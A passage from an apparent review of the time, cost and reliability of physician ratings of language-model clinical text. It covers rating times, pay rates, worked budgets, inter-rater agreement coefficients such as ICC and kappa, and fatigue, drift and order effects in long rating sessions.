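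Short texts take longer to rate than their length suggests. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to patients' questions. The answers were about 100 words long and came without a patient record, but each rating took four minutes on average, and nearly eight when the physicians scored six sentences separately. A medical team in *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation* (2024) rated 94 answers in about six hours, or about four minutes each.

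Other studies fall far above or below these figures. Physicians in *BanTMedQA* (2026), which covers medical questions in Bengali, took about a minute per rating. Physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) spent about half an hour comparing two answers and checking them against a detailed rubric. Rating time seems to depend at least as much on the amount of checking as on the number of words.

A rating can also take as long as the work it evaluates. Clinicians in *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* took an average of 5.1 minutes to review a model-drafted patient leaflet, longer than a whole-answer rating took in *CQA-Eval*. Croxford and colleagues note the irony that evaluating tools meant to relieve clinicians takes more of their time.

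### What raters earn

Hourly pay also varies widely. *MedMMV* (2025) paid licensed physicians $20 an hour to rate clinical cases, which it calls a standard market rate. *MedFabric* (2026) paid $50 an hour to people in the United States with biomedical training, who were not necessarily clinicians.

Two further studies paid experts for work done before any rating. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), Japanese physicians wrote and reviewed test cases. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), Shah, Hines and colleagues had 20 clinicians write rubrics, each a list of weighted criteria for one patient's case. At $100 an hour, they put the cost at $29.50 for each of the 3,108 rubrics that passed a validation test. The final dataset used only 1,646 of these, which raises the cost to about $56 per rubric used.

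| Task | Rater | Minutes | Pay per hour | Cost per item | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary against 3,000 words of notes | Physicians, junior and senior | 10.9 and 9.8 | – | – | PDSQI-9 study |
| Rate a 100-word answer as a whole | Freelance physicians | 4.0 | $25 | $1.66 | Bologna and colleagues |
| Rate six sentences of the answer | Freelance physicians | 7.7 | $25 | $3.19 | Bologna and colleagues |
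| Rate an answer | Medical team | 3.8 | – | – | *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation* |
| Rate an answer in Bengali | Physicians | 1 | 300 taka | 5 taka | *BanTMedQA* |
| Compare two answers using a rubric | Licensed physicians | 30 | $8 | $4 | *ProMedical* |
| Rate a clinical case on two scales | Licensed physicians | – | $20 | – | *MedMMV* |
| Find invented content in research abstracts | People with biomedical training | – | $50 | – | *MedFabric* |
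| Write a rubric | Clinicians | 17.7 | $100 | $29.50 | Shah and colleagues |
| Write a test case and review it twice | Physicians | 60 (planned) | 10,750 yen | 10,750 yen | *JHealthBench-L* |

*ProMedical* paid $4 per comparison, which it describes as competitive. That may be true by the standards of ordinary text annotation, but its physicians all had at least five years of practice and earned about $8 an hour. *BanTMedQA* uses a better comparison, the full entry-level pay of a government-employed physician in Bangladesh, or about 346 taka an hour. Its raters earned 87% of that per hour of rating.

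The hourly rate of $25 in *CQA-Eval* matched what the freelancers had suggested. Bologna and colleagues hired them through the online marketplace Upwork and checked their credentials as well as they could, but acknowledge that some may be outdated, overstated or false. They also ran two pilot rounds to test the candidates' expertise. A low hourly rate can therefore mean more checking for the research team.

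### A worked budget

No row in the table gives both time and pay for a rating against a patient's notes, so estimating a budget requires combining studies. At the median of 10.9 minutes each, the 779 PDSQI-9 ratings would take about 142 hours and cost about $3,500 at $25 an hour or $14,200 at $100. The actual number of hours was probably a little higher, because the slow ratings were further from the median than the fast ones.

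These totals are about $4.50 and $18 per rating. The previous section's examples used $25, which is 15 minutes at $100 an hour, a reasonable figure for a record somewhat longer than those in the PDSQI-9 study. A smaller study can still be useful. The PDSQI-9 team calculated that it needed at least 84 ratings from each of five physicians to estimate agreement with the precision it wanted. Those 420 ratings would take 77 hours and cost between $1,900 and $7,700.

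Comparing systems on the same patients saves reading time. If reading the record takes 7 of the 10.9 minutes, roughly as in the primary care study, and reading and scoring the summary takes the other 3.9, a physician can rate two summaries of one record in about 15 minutes instead of 22. The comparison in the previous section that needed 322 cases to detect a gap of 0.20 would then take 80 hours, or about $8,000 at $100 an hour. That is half the earlier estimate of $16,000, which was based on $25 per rating.

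Rare errors are still expensive to measure. Telling a serious error rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 notes from each system. If each of the 4,600 notes has its own record, the reading and scoring take about 840 hours, which costs $21,000 at the low rate and $84,000 at $100 an hour.

Costs grow quickly when a hospital wants to compare several systems and keep the results up to date. The next table starts from the 779 ratings and assumes that physicians read each record once and rate all the systems' summaries of it. It then assumes four releases of each system in a year, and finally a separate set of records and raters for each of three specialties:

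| Scope | Hours | At $25 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 142 | $3,500 | $14,200 |
| Four systems | 295 | $7,400 | $29,500 |
| Four systems, four releases each | 1,180 | $29,500 | $118,000 |
| The same in three specialties | 3,540 | $88,500 | $354,000 |

The total in the last row is about 1.7 years of full-time work for one physician. A hospital could reduce it by testing only the systems that have changed, or by using a smaller sample for minor updates. With four systems, reading and scoring the summaries takes more than two thirds of the time, so shorter summaries or fewer items to score would also save time.

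The number of ratings multiplies in the same way in published studies. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* put 50 questions about mouth cancer to six models, three times each. Three reviewers rated every answer, giving 2,700 ratings. At four minutes each, as in *CQA-Eval*, these would take 180 hours. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, four models answering questions about 40 cases would produce an estimated 1,600 to 2,000 pages. Human raters would need expertise in peripheral vascular surgery, interventional cardiology and neuroendovascular medicine (the treatment of blood vessels in the brain from the inside).

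### Limits that money does not remove

Few physicians have all three of those specialties, whatever the pay. A team can divide the cases among specialists, but each then rates only part of the sample, which makes it harder to tell whether low ratings come from a strict rater or a difficult set of cases. Recruitment can also fall short within one specialty, as it did in Golchini and colleagues' emergency study.

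Raters also need training before they begin scoring. For the PDSQI-9 study, three senior physicians rated three example cases as reference material. They then held a live training session, followed by practice days, and every rater completed three more cases before starting on the full dataset. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, four raters practised on 20 blood count reports and repeated the exercise until they reached a consensus and a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.7.

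If a PDSQI-9 rating takes 10.9 minutes, one practice round of 20 texts takes a physician about 3.6 hours. For seven physicians, that adds 25 hours to the 142. Practice also weakens the case for one of the better designs in the previous section, in which ten physicians rated 30 texts each, because 20 practice texts would add two thirds to each physician's workload. Each additional rater therefore requires more time than the ratings alone take.

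Privacy rules restrict who can do the work. The PDSQI-9 team used real patient records, so it ran one model in the health system's secure cloud and the others on local servers, in line with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Shah and colleagues removed identifying details from their records with software, then by manual review. *MedMMV* showed its raters only de-identified cases, and *MedFabric* used published abstracts instead of patient data.

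The low end of the budget is doubtful for clinical notes because the $25 hourly rate comes from freelancers who rated answers to general health questions, which involved no patient records. A hospital that wants freelancers to rate its discharge summaries must first de-identify the records or give the freelancers secure access. Otherwise it has to use its own physicians, who are likely to cost more than $25 an hour and have patients to see.

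Clinicians also fit this work around other duties. The rubric project took a total of 919 hours from 20 clinicians over five months, or about two hours a week each. At that pace, seven physicians would need nearly ten weeks for the 142 hours of PDSQI-9 ratings. Practice may speed up the work somewhat, since half of the clinicians in the rubric project reported getting faster, while the other half noticed no change.

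Models can also change before a study's results come out. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of a documentation system, and its median score rose from about 83% to 95% when they updated the underlying models partway through. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with physicians on decisions about what care patients needed. Its results came out in September 2026, but one of the models was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that diagnostic test sets built by experts also do not scale or refresh fast enough to keep up with medical models.

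A physician's rating applies to only one text, so each new model release requires new texts and new ratings. At the pace of the rubric project, 20 clinicians would take 19 months to complete the largest programme in the budget, which covers only one year of releases.

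## How far clinicians agree

The budgets above depend on how far clinicians agree. Published agreement ranges from almost none to good, sometimes within one study. Much of this variation comes from how much the rated texts differ from one another.

### From PDQI-9 to PDSQI-9

The PDSQI-9 questionnaire, which supplied the rating times for much of the budget, is based on PDQI-9, an older questionnaire for notes written by people. PDQI-9 raters score a note from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely") on nine qualities, each with a short description of an ideal note: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012) tested it in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*. Two groups of physicians rated admission notes, progress notes and discharge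 summaries, and reached an ICC of 0.83.

The result was very different for ordinary emergency notes. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, had emergency physicians and nurses rate 220 notes from an Australian hospital, with two raters per note. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.07, consistent with no relation. Some raters typically gave lower scores than others, and the scores did not distinguish good notes from poor ones.

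Walker and colleagues also report a high Cronbach's alpha, 0.93. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, Cronbach's alpha measures whether one rater's answers to the nine items rise and fall together. A nurse who likes a note may well give it high marks on every item, and that produces a high Cronbach's alpha even if no colleague shares the opinion.

Vague wording may be part of the trouble. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, left out "useful" because its description, an "extremely relevant" note, was judged too ambiguous to apply.

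In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, the Wisconsin team adapted the list to summaries written by language models. It kept seven of the qualities and replaced "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" with "cited" (whether the summary points to the notes behind its statements) and "stigmatizing" (whether it uses language that demeans the patient). Experts settled the content in three rounds of a semi-Delphi process, a structured way for a panel to work towards consensus. Seven physicians then trained on shared examples and produced the 779 ratings.

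The two overall figures for their agreement seem to contradict each other. The ICC was 0.867, which most readers would call good, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.575, which is moderate at best. Most of the gap comes from averaging. The ICC describes the mean of five raters, and the Spearman-Brown formula turns it into 0.57 for one rater, almost the same as the alpha. This ICC also ignores differences in strictness, while alpha counts them, so the close match suggests that strictness played only a small part. (The published 95% confidence interval for the ICC, 0.867 to 0.868, is implausibly narrow. Even 200 summaries scored by all five raters would leave a range of about 0.83 to 0.89.)

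Agreement varied widely between qualities. Alpha was 0.765 for "cited", 0.394 for "accurate" and 0.146 for "comprehensible". A rater can quickly see whether a summary has citations, but judging its accuracy means comparing it with some 3,000 words of notes. Two physicians who skim different parts of the notes will catch different errors. Agreement on "comprehensible" was low probably because language models seldom write sentences that a physician cannot follow, so most summaries deserve similar scores and the remaining variation is largely chance.

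A hospital that rates its own system's summaries should expect less agreement than 0.575. The Wisconsin team used prompts designed to induce errors for half of its 200 summaries. This was a sensible way to confirm that the questionnaire could distinguish good summaries from bad ones, but it also increased the variation between summaries, which raises reliability. If the induced errors accounted for half of the true variation, a single rater's reliability of 0.57 would fall to about 0.40 without them.

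### When the texts hardly differ

Raters can disagree about ordinary output even when the scale has detailed anchors. Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, had seven models explain 23 Japanese pathology cases for a new resident. Five pathologists and three clinicians scored the explanations from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the text was free of medical error and usable without revision, and a 2 meant it had important medical errors or needed major revision.

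The highest single-rater ICC for any model was 0.138 among the pathologists and 0.226 among the clinicians. At 0.138, a reliable average requires 25 raters, as calculated earlier. Kawai and colleagues computed the ICC separately for each model, so differences between good and bad models could not raise it. The scale's anchors may also have done little to improve agreement, since a score of 2 could mean a dangerous error or just a badly organised text.

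A diabetes study shows how strongly measured agreement depends on how much the rated texts differ. In *CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 30 senior clinicians rated six treatment plans for one patient, four by AI systems and two by physicians. Their single-rater ICC across the six plans was 0.771 for conventional drug treatment but only 0.045 for diagnosis.

The clinicians were only somewhat more united on treatment. The published standard deviations imply that the variance among raters scoring the same plan averaged about 0.56 for treatment and 0.84 for diagnosis. The plans themselves differed far more. Their mean scores ran from 1.4 to 4.1 for treatment and only from 3.7 to 4.3 for diagnosis, so the variance between plans was nearly 40 times larger for treatment. (With six plans for one patient, both ICCs are rough. The 95% interval for treatment runs from 0.556 to 0.953.)

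The treatment scores were a poor guide to content, even though agreement was strong. All three general-purpose chatbots scored badly, with means between 1.37 and 1.60. Two clinicians later checked the chatbots' advice on eight points, including thyroid problems, screening for complications and drug safety. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, had the lowest mean of the three but covered five of the eight points adequately, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek covered none adequately.

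For *Beyond accuracy*, a study of care after childbirth, Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026) had the same three experts rate several kinds of output from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. For answers to 30 standard questions based on guidelines, single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.186 for safety to 0.470 for clinical management. For answers to real questions from 120 women, the ICC was 0.740 for safety and 0.826 for completeness.

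Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to what amounts to a ceiling effect. Nearly all answers to the standard questions scored well, so the experts had to separate good answers from slightly better ones. However, ChatGPT's final correctness score, the median of the three experts' ratings, was exactly 4 for all 90 of its answers, one point below the maximum, so "ceiling" does not quite fit every item. Scores that bunch in the middle of a scale lower reliability just as much.

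The high figures are also hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues calculated them from both models' pooled scores. On the women's questions, ChatGPT averaged 4.68 for completeness, while DeepSeek's final score was 3 every time. The gap between the models accounts for about 86% of the variance in these final scores, so an ICC of 0.826 mostly reflects the experts' ability to tell the two models apart. A hospital that has already bought one model needs to know which of that model's answers are incomplete, and experts could agree much less about that.

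Pooling scores from different models can even hide a true ceiling. In a third task, all 120 of ChatGPT's nursing care plans received a final safety score of 5. The panel ICC for safety was still 0.841 because it also covered DeepSeek's plans, which averaged 3.61.

The table below compares the qualities on which raters agreed most and least in these studies. It also includes *MedTutor* (Jang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026), in which radiologists rated teaching material that models had written from radiology reports. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha for PDSQI-9 and *MedTutor* and single-rater ICCs for the rest.

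| Study | Raters | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDSQI-9 study | Seven physicians | Cited, 0.765 | Comprehensible, 0.146 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 senior clinicians | Drug treatment, 0.771 | Diagnosis, 0.045 |
| Zhao and colleagues, standard questions | Three obstetric experts | Clinical management, 0.470 | Safety, 0.186 |
| Zhao and colleagues, women's questions | The same three | Completeness, 0.826 | Readability, 0.339 |
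| Jang and colleagues | Two radiologists | Textbook summaries, 0.661 | Multiple-choice questions, 0.048 |

Ease of reading had the lowest agreement twice, but the other items had no stable ranking. Agreement on safety rose from 0.186 to 0.740 when the same experts moved to a different task. A team therefore cannot assume that an item's reliability in an earlier study will hold for its own notes. It needs to pilot the item on the kind of text it plans to rate.

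### Coefficients that flatter the raters

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) reports on one of the largest panels. In Flanders, 31 clinicians, 29 of them physicians, rated the same 30 summaries of Dutch-language discharge letters. For each summary, they answered 61 yes/no questions about layout and 33 about content, then gave an overall score from 1 to 4. The ICC for all the yes/no questions together was 0.945, while the median Cohen's kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36.

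Deschepper attributes this gap partly to lopsided answers, since 88% of the layout answers were "yes". The size of the panel could explain nearly all of it. The article does not specify the form of its ICCs, but if they measure the reliability of the 31 raters' average, an ICC of 0.945 corresponds to 0.36 for one rater, which equals the median kappa. The ICC of 0.908 for content alone would become 0.24, and the 0.776 for the overall score would become 0.10. If so, one clinician's overall score contains very little information about which summaries are better.

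The clinicians agreed least about medication. On a typical content question in that section, 69% gave the same answer, compared with 92% for medical history.

Another coefficient can look high without any averaging. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, tested software from the company Suki that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Two reviewers in each of five specialties rated the drafts and physicians' notes with an adapted PDQI-9. Palm and colleagues, some of whom worked for Suki, describe agreement as high overall, based on a coefficient called r_WG:

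r_WG = 1 − (variance between the raters' scores / variance if scores were spread evenly over the scale)

On a five-point scale, the variance of evenly spread scores is 2. Suppose two raters each toss a coin to decide whether to give a note a 4 or a 5. They differ half the time, and the average variance between their scores is 0.25. That gives an r_WG of 0.875, well above the study's threshold of 0.7 for high agreement, even though the scores are random. The average scores in the study ran from 3.72 to 4.83, so many ratings were probably 4s or 5s.

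A cautious team can report several agreement coefficients. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* found moderate or good agreement on a new instrument, depending on the coefficient.

### Training and seniority

There is little evidence that more experienced raters agree more. The PDSQI-9 team found no difference between junior and senior physicians, but the comparison was small and could have missed a modest one. Deschepper found no significant difference in overall score between hospital specialists and general practitioners, but the confidence interval was wide. The specialists' odds of giving a higher score could have been between a third and 1.4 times the general practitioners' odds.

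In other studies, experienced clinicians still agreed poorly. Of the 30 clinicians in the diabetes study, 28 had more than ten years of practice. Zhao and colleagues' three experts each had more than 15 years, and they discussed sample answers at different score levels before they began rating. Their single-rater reliability for safety on the standard questions was still only 0.186. None of these studies compared trained raters with untrained ones, so training may still have improved agreement.

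Training is most likely to help with raters whose scores differ from everyone else's. One of Palm and colleagues' cardiology reviewers consistently scored lower than the others. This had little effect on the comparison between software and physicians, but it made scores from different specialties hard to compare. In Flanders, one clinician agreed much less with the others, and Deschepper suggests that delays in starting and finishing the work may have contributed. Protected time might have helped more than further training.

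### Why physicians split in HealthBench

HealthBench, a test set from OpenAI, has far more data than any of these panels. Physicians judged whether chatbots' answers to health questions met specific criteria, for example on referring emergencies or asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes/no judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged against one criterion. Exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

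Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the judgments by source. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise in individual cases, which includes both how individual physicians react to particular answers and inconsistency in their judgments.

The finding that physician identity explains only a small share of the disagreement is convincing, because the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians. Differences in how strictly physicians grade are evidently not the main cause.

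Their reading of the 81.8% goes too far. The statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion, but none for the case. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference still ends up in the remainder, even though it is what the ratings are supposed to measure.

The published totals allow a rough correction. Physicians said "met" in 77% of judgments, so two unrelated judgments would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. Two physicians judging the same case differed about 22% of the time. That gives

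κ ≈ 1 − 0.220 / 0.354 ≈ 0.38

In terms of variance, about 62% of the total is disagreement within cases and 38% is difference between cases. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 38 points, which leaves about 22 for real differences between answers:

| Source of variance | Published analysis | With cases separated |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Physician's general strictness | 2.4% | 2.4% |
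| Differences between answers that physicians agree on | Part of the 81.8% | About 22% |
| Disagreement about a particular case | Part of the 81.8% | About 60% |

Disagreement about particular cases is still the largest source of variation, so the main conclusion holds, though less strongly. A kappa of 0.38 also slightly overstates agreement, because it includes physicians' agreement that some criteria are easy. For answers judged against the same criterion, the corresponding figure is about 0.26.

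The share of variance that comes from the texts (the ICC) is about 0.38 in HealthBench, which is not very different from the ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another medical benchmark. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast that 0.43 with their 2.4% and suggest that yes/no labels may partly explain the gap, but the 2.4% is the share of variance that comes from the physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas had little success in predicting which cases physicians would disagree on. Medical specialty, answer length and numerical representations of the text's meaning helped little. The most useful predictor was the type of uncertainty in the case, which physicians had labelled by consensus for 8,526 cases. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, and on 13.2% of cases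 with no uncertainty.

This suggests that test designers could reduce disagreement by giving fuller information about the patient. However, missing information explains only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the analysis did not adjust for the criterion being graded. Graders may have judged the incomplete questions against harder criteria. Graders disagreed most often on criteria about seeking context (30.0% of cases) and least often on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). The criterion alone explains 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, enough to account for the whole effect of missing information.

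### Error to remove or opinion to report

One of the Flemish letters listed vitamin D among a patient's medicines on admission but not at discharge. The model's summary described it as "unchanged". Some raters marked this as invented because vitamin D was missing from the discharge list, but others did not.

One could treat the split as a measurement error, because the raters had no rule for a medicine that disappears from the list and would probably have agreed if they had been given one. Deschepper found the same problem with the instruction to "show temporary medication", which raters interpreted differently even where the summary was not wrong. Clearer instructions would remove such disagreement without suppressing anyone's medical opinion.

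Individual physicians are also inconsistent in their own judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an experiment in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Such inconsistency is hard to defend as a legitimate difference in clinical judgment. A rater can also be factually wrong, for example by scoring a summary as accurate when it includes a treatment that, according to the patient's record, nobody gave.

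Others would say that the split over vitamin D shows that the summary is ambiguous. One general practitioner who receives it may conclude that the patient should keep taking the vitamin, while another may suspect an oversight and call the hospital. A rule for raters would produce agreement in the study, but general practitioners would still read the summary differently. Training raters until they all agree has a similar problem, because kappa rises whether they have learned to spot errors or to follow the habits of the most senior person in the group.

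Some differences between physicians are also reasonable. HealthBench lists risk tolerance and communication style among the causes of disagreement. Two competent physicians can differ on whether a symptom needs a visit today or tomorrow, and an average score of 3 would describe neither view. Kawai and colleagues suspect that style preferences explain part of the low agreement in their study, and they suggest tailoring reports to institutions and individuals. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that when physicians' labels are reduced to one correct answer, a model's answer appears wrong if it matches the minority view.

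Palm and colleagues may have found differences of this kind. The two obstetrics reviewers preferred the physician's notes in 88% and 65% of cases, while both cardiology reviewers more often preferred the software's. But a single physician in each specialty wrote all of its comparison notes, so the reason may be that the obstetrician wrote better notes than the cardiologist.

In most studies, it is impossible to tell whether physicians disagree because they hold different stable opinions or because they score inconsistently, since each physician rates a text only once. Having physicians rate some texts twice, with a long enough gap to forget their first scores, would separate the two. Suppose that two physicians' scores for the same texts have a correlation of 0.4, and that one physician's scores on two occasions have a correlation of 0.6. Ignoring differences in how strict physicians are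 overall, 40% of the variance then comes from quality that physicians agree on, 20% from each physician's own stable opinion, and 40% from inconsistency. At the PDSQI-9 pace, having three physicians repeat 30 notes would take about 16 hours in total.

Without such data, the choice has to depend on the question. For factual items such as accuracy, a team can ask raters who disagree to check the record and correct whichever score was wrong. For usefulness or style, reporting the spread makes more sense, by specialty if the panel is large enough. A safety item usually combines a factual question, whether the note contains an error, with one that is partly a matter of judgment, how much harm the error could do. A team would do better to ask these separately.

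## Fatigue, drift and order effects in long rating sessions

A physician who gives the same note a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Friday may just be inconsistent, but scores can also change systematically as the work goes on. Researchers often put this down to fatigue, a word that covers at least four different problems:

| Problem | What happens | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful reading | The rater skims or stops checking the record | Time per text changes, and the rater misses more known errors late in the session |
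| Severity drift | The rater becomes stricter or more lenient | Average scores fall or rise over the session, even in random order |
| Narrowing | The rater settles on a favourite score | Scores spread less, and runs of the same score get longer |
| Carry-over | The last text influences the next score | A score depends on the one just before it |

Raters may become stricter or more lenient during a session and still notice every error. If they start using a narrower range of scores, they hide real differences between texts, which lowers reliability. The score given to one text can also influence the next. Psychologists call this assimilation when the new score moves towards the previous one and contrast when it moves away.

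An attentive rater can still give long runs of the same score. When items are in random order, the chance that two neighbouring scores match is the sum of the squared shares of each score, and the average run length is about 1 / (1 − that sum). If 80% of a physician's scores are 5s and the rest are 4s, the sum is 0.68 and the average run is about three. Clinical ratings often bunch at the top of the scale, so a team should compare a rater's average run with the length expected from this formula before suspecting inattention.

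### Little direct evidence from clinical text

There is little direct evidence of these effects among clinicians rating generated text. Bologna and colleagues surveyed their physicians about workload, but the survey cannot show whether their scores changed. Half of the clinicians who wrote rubrics for Shah and colleagues said they got faster, which could be due to practice or carelessness.

Ratings may have drifted in the Seoul study of emergency notes, where each rater worked through 300 screens. In the first 50 cases, completeness averaged 4.43 for assisted notes and 4.20 for manual ones. The overall averages imply that the remaining ratings averaged about 4.19 and 4.00. Both versions thus fell by 0.20 to 0.24 points, about as much as the gap between them. The raters may have become stricter, or the early notes may have been better. Neither would have biased the comparison, because all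 versions of a case appeared on the same screen.

### Radiologists late in a session

Radiology has much better data. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed breast X-rays from about 1.07 million women in England, which 360 experts had read at their own pace. At the start of a session, the experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests. By the 200th case without a break of at least 20 minutes, they recalled 3.24%, and the average time per case had fallen from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. Their cancer detection rate did not change, so the recalls they no longer made were mostly false alarms.

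In one arm of the trial behind these data, the two experts for each woman read the cases in opposite orders. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the decline. The most likely explanation is that the experts raised their threshold for calling something suspicious. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, which covers about 3 million readings in Norway, did find a loss of sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader flags), but only from 88.7% at the 10th case to 87.7% at the 60th.

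Laboratory results are worse. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments and found that time per case fell by 9% to 23% over a session. In the experiment with the largest drop in sensitivity, readers' sensitivity to nodules on chest CT scans fell by 41 percentage points over 100 cases. Readers gave their lowest score, meaning no sign of a nodule, to 10% of the scans with nodules in the first 25 cases and to 41% in the last 25. The software scrolled through each scan at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down for a hard one. The experiment also used only a few case orders, so harder scans may have come late. Sessions of 27 or 50 breast X-rays showed no significant decline.

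As in the laboratory, no patient comes to harm if a rater misses an error. However, raters of clinical text can usually set their own pace, and at ten minutes per text they rate only 12 in two hours, so a limit of 50 or 100 cases has little relevance for them. The shift in threshold is more likely to occur in rating studies too. If physicians flagged 30% fewer problems by the end of a session, as the English experts did with recalls, the last texts would look safer than the first. Nobody knows whether most of the missing flags would again be false alarms.

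Work before the session can also affect ratings. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 40 readers looked for bone fractures before and after a day of clinical work. The area under the curve, roughly the probability that a reader scores a fractured bone as more suspicious than a healthy one, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Clinicians who rate notes after a shift might lose about as much accuracy. Good scheduling may prevent this. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that capped shifts at 12 hours and required rest around night shifts. Its emergency reports needed no more corrections at night than by day, though its nights were also less busy.

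### Scorers of essays and speech

Essay scoring is closer to clinical rating because scorers read prose and apply a scale. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, studied 88 scorers who marked 67,500 English essays in five days, on a 20-point scale and in random order. When four of a scorer's last nine scores were high (16 or more), the next score was 0.59 points higher than when only one was, all else being equal. That is 13% of a standard deviation, which would be about 0.1 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8. The effect was weaker among more experienced scorers.

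Part of this apparent carry-over could be drift, since a scorer in a lenient spell also gives several high scores in a row, and the statistical model had no term for time. The direction of carry-over is also hard to predict. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues cite a study of the US medical licensing examination that used a similar method and found contrast, where scores move away from the previous score. They also cite earlier work in which longer intervals between essays were associated with weaker assimilation, where scores move toward the previous one. Carry-over is therefore probably small when a physician reads a new patient's record between two scores, and larger for short chatbot answers to similar questions.

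Drift seems to affect only some scorers. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022), ten scorers marked 134 essays over four days, and most kept nearly the same severity. The least stable scorer became stricter by 0.58 standard deviations of essay quality between the second and fourth days, so an essay marked on the fourth day had to be that much better to earn the same score. A clinical panel of three could easily include one such person, with only two other raters to dilute the effect.

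The best evidence on session length comes from the scoring of spoken English. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared 72 scorers under four work schedules. They measured accuracy with 5,446 recordings that had been assigned scores in advance. Accuracy was high overall, and scorers with shorter shifts or sessions did better on average. The best schedule was a six-hour day divided into three two-hour sessions. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found that evening scorers were slightly less accurate than day scorers, and one explanation it gives is that a shift can be too short to settle into. Clinicians who fit ratings in between patients might have the same problem.

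### Agreement that fell across batches

Rating quality can decline over a long project even when each session is short. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, a decline that the overall figure of 0.76 does not show. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Chance alone would give runs of about 1.6 with the final mix of labels, so the tendency to repeat labels was modest.

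The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the biggest jump in speed came before agreement fell. The time between the students' labels predicted agreement better than their speed did. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having raters work through each batch in the same short period. The evidence for this is weak because the early batches were also the ones that the students labelled close together, and students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may have been in the same room, where they could confer.

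Tweets take seconds to rate and clinical summaries take minutes, so the size of this decline is weak evidence about physicians. The later batches also coincided with coursework deadlines and exam preparation, and clinicians face a similar conflict when they have ratings to do during a busy month on the ward. Practice can also improve ratings. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), annotators' work on generated summaries improved over the project as they learned the guidelines.

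### How a fixed order creates a false difference

Suppose a physician rates 75 notes from system A and then 75 equally good notes from system B, becoming steadily stricter by a total of 0.4 points over the session. This drift lowers A's scores by 0.1 on average and B's by 0.3. System A then appears better by 0.2 points, as large as the real differences that many studies are designed to detect. With steady drift and equal blocks, the false gap is half the total drift.

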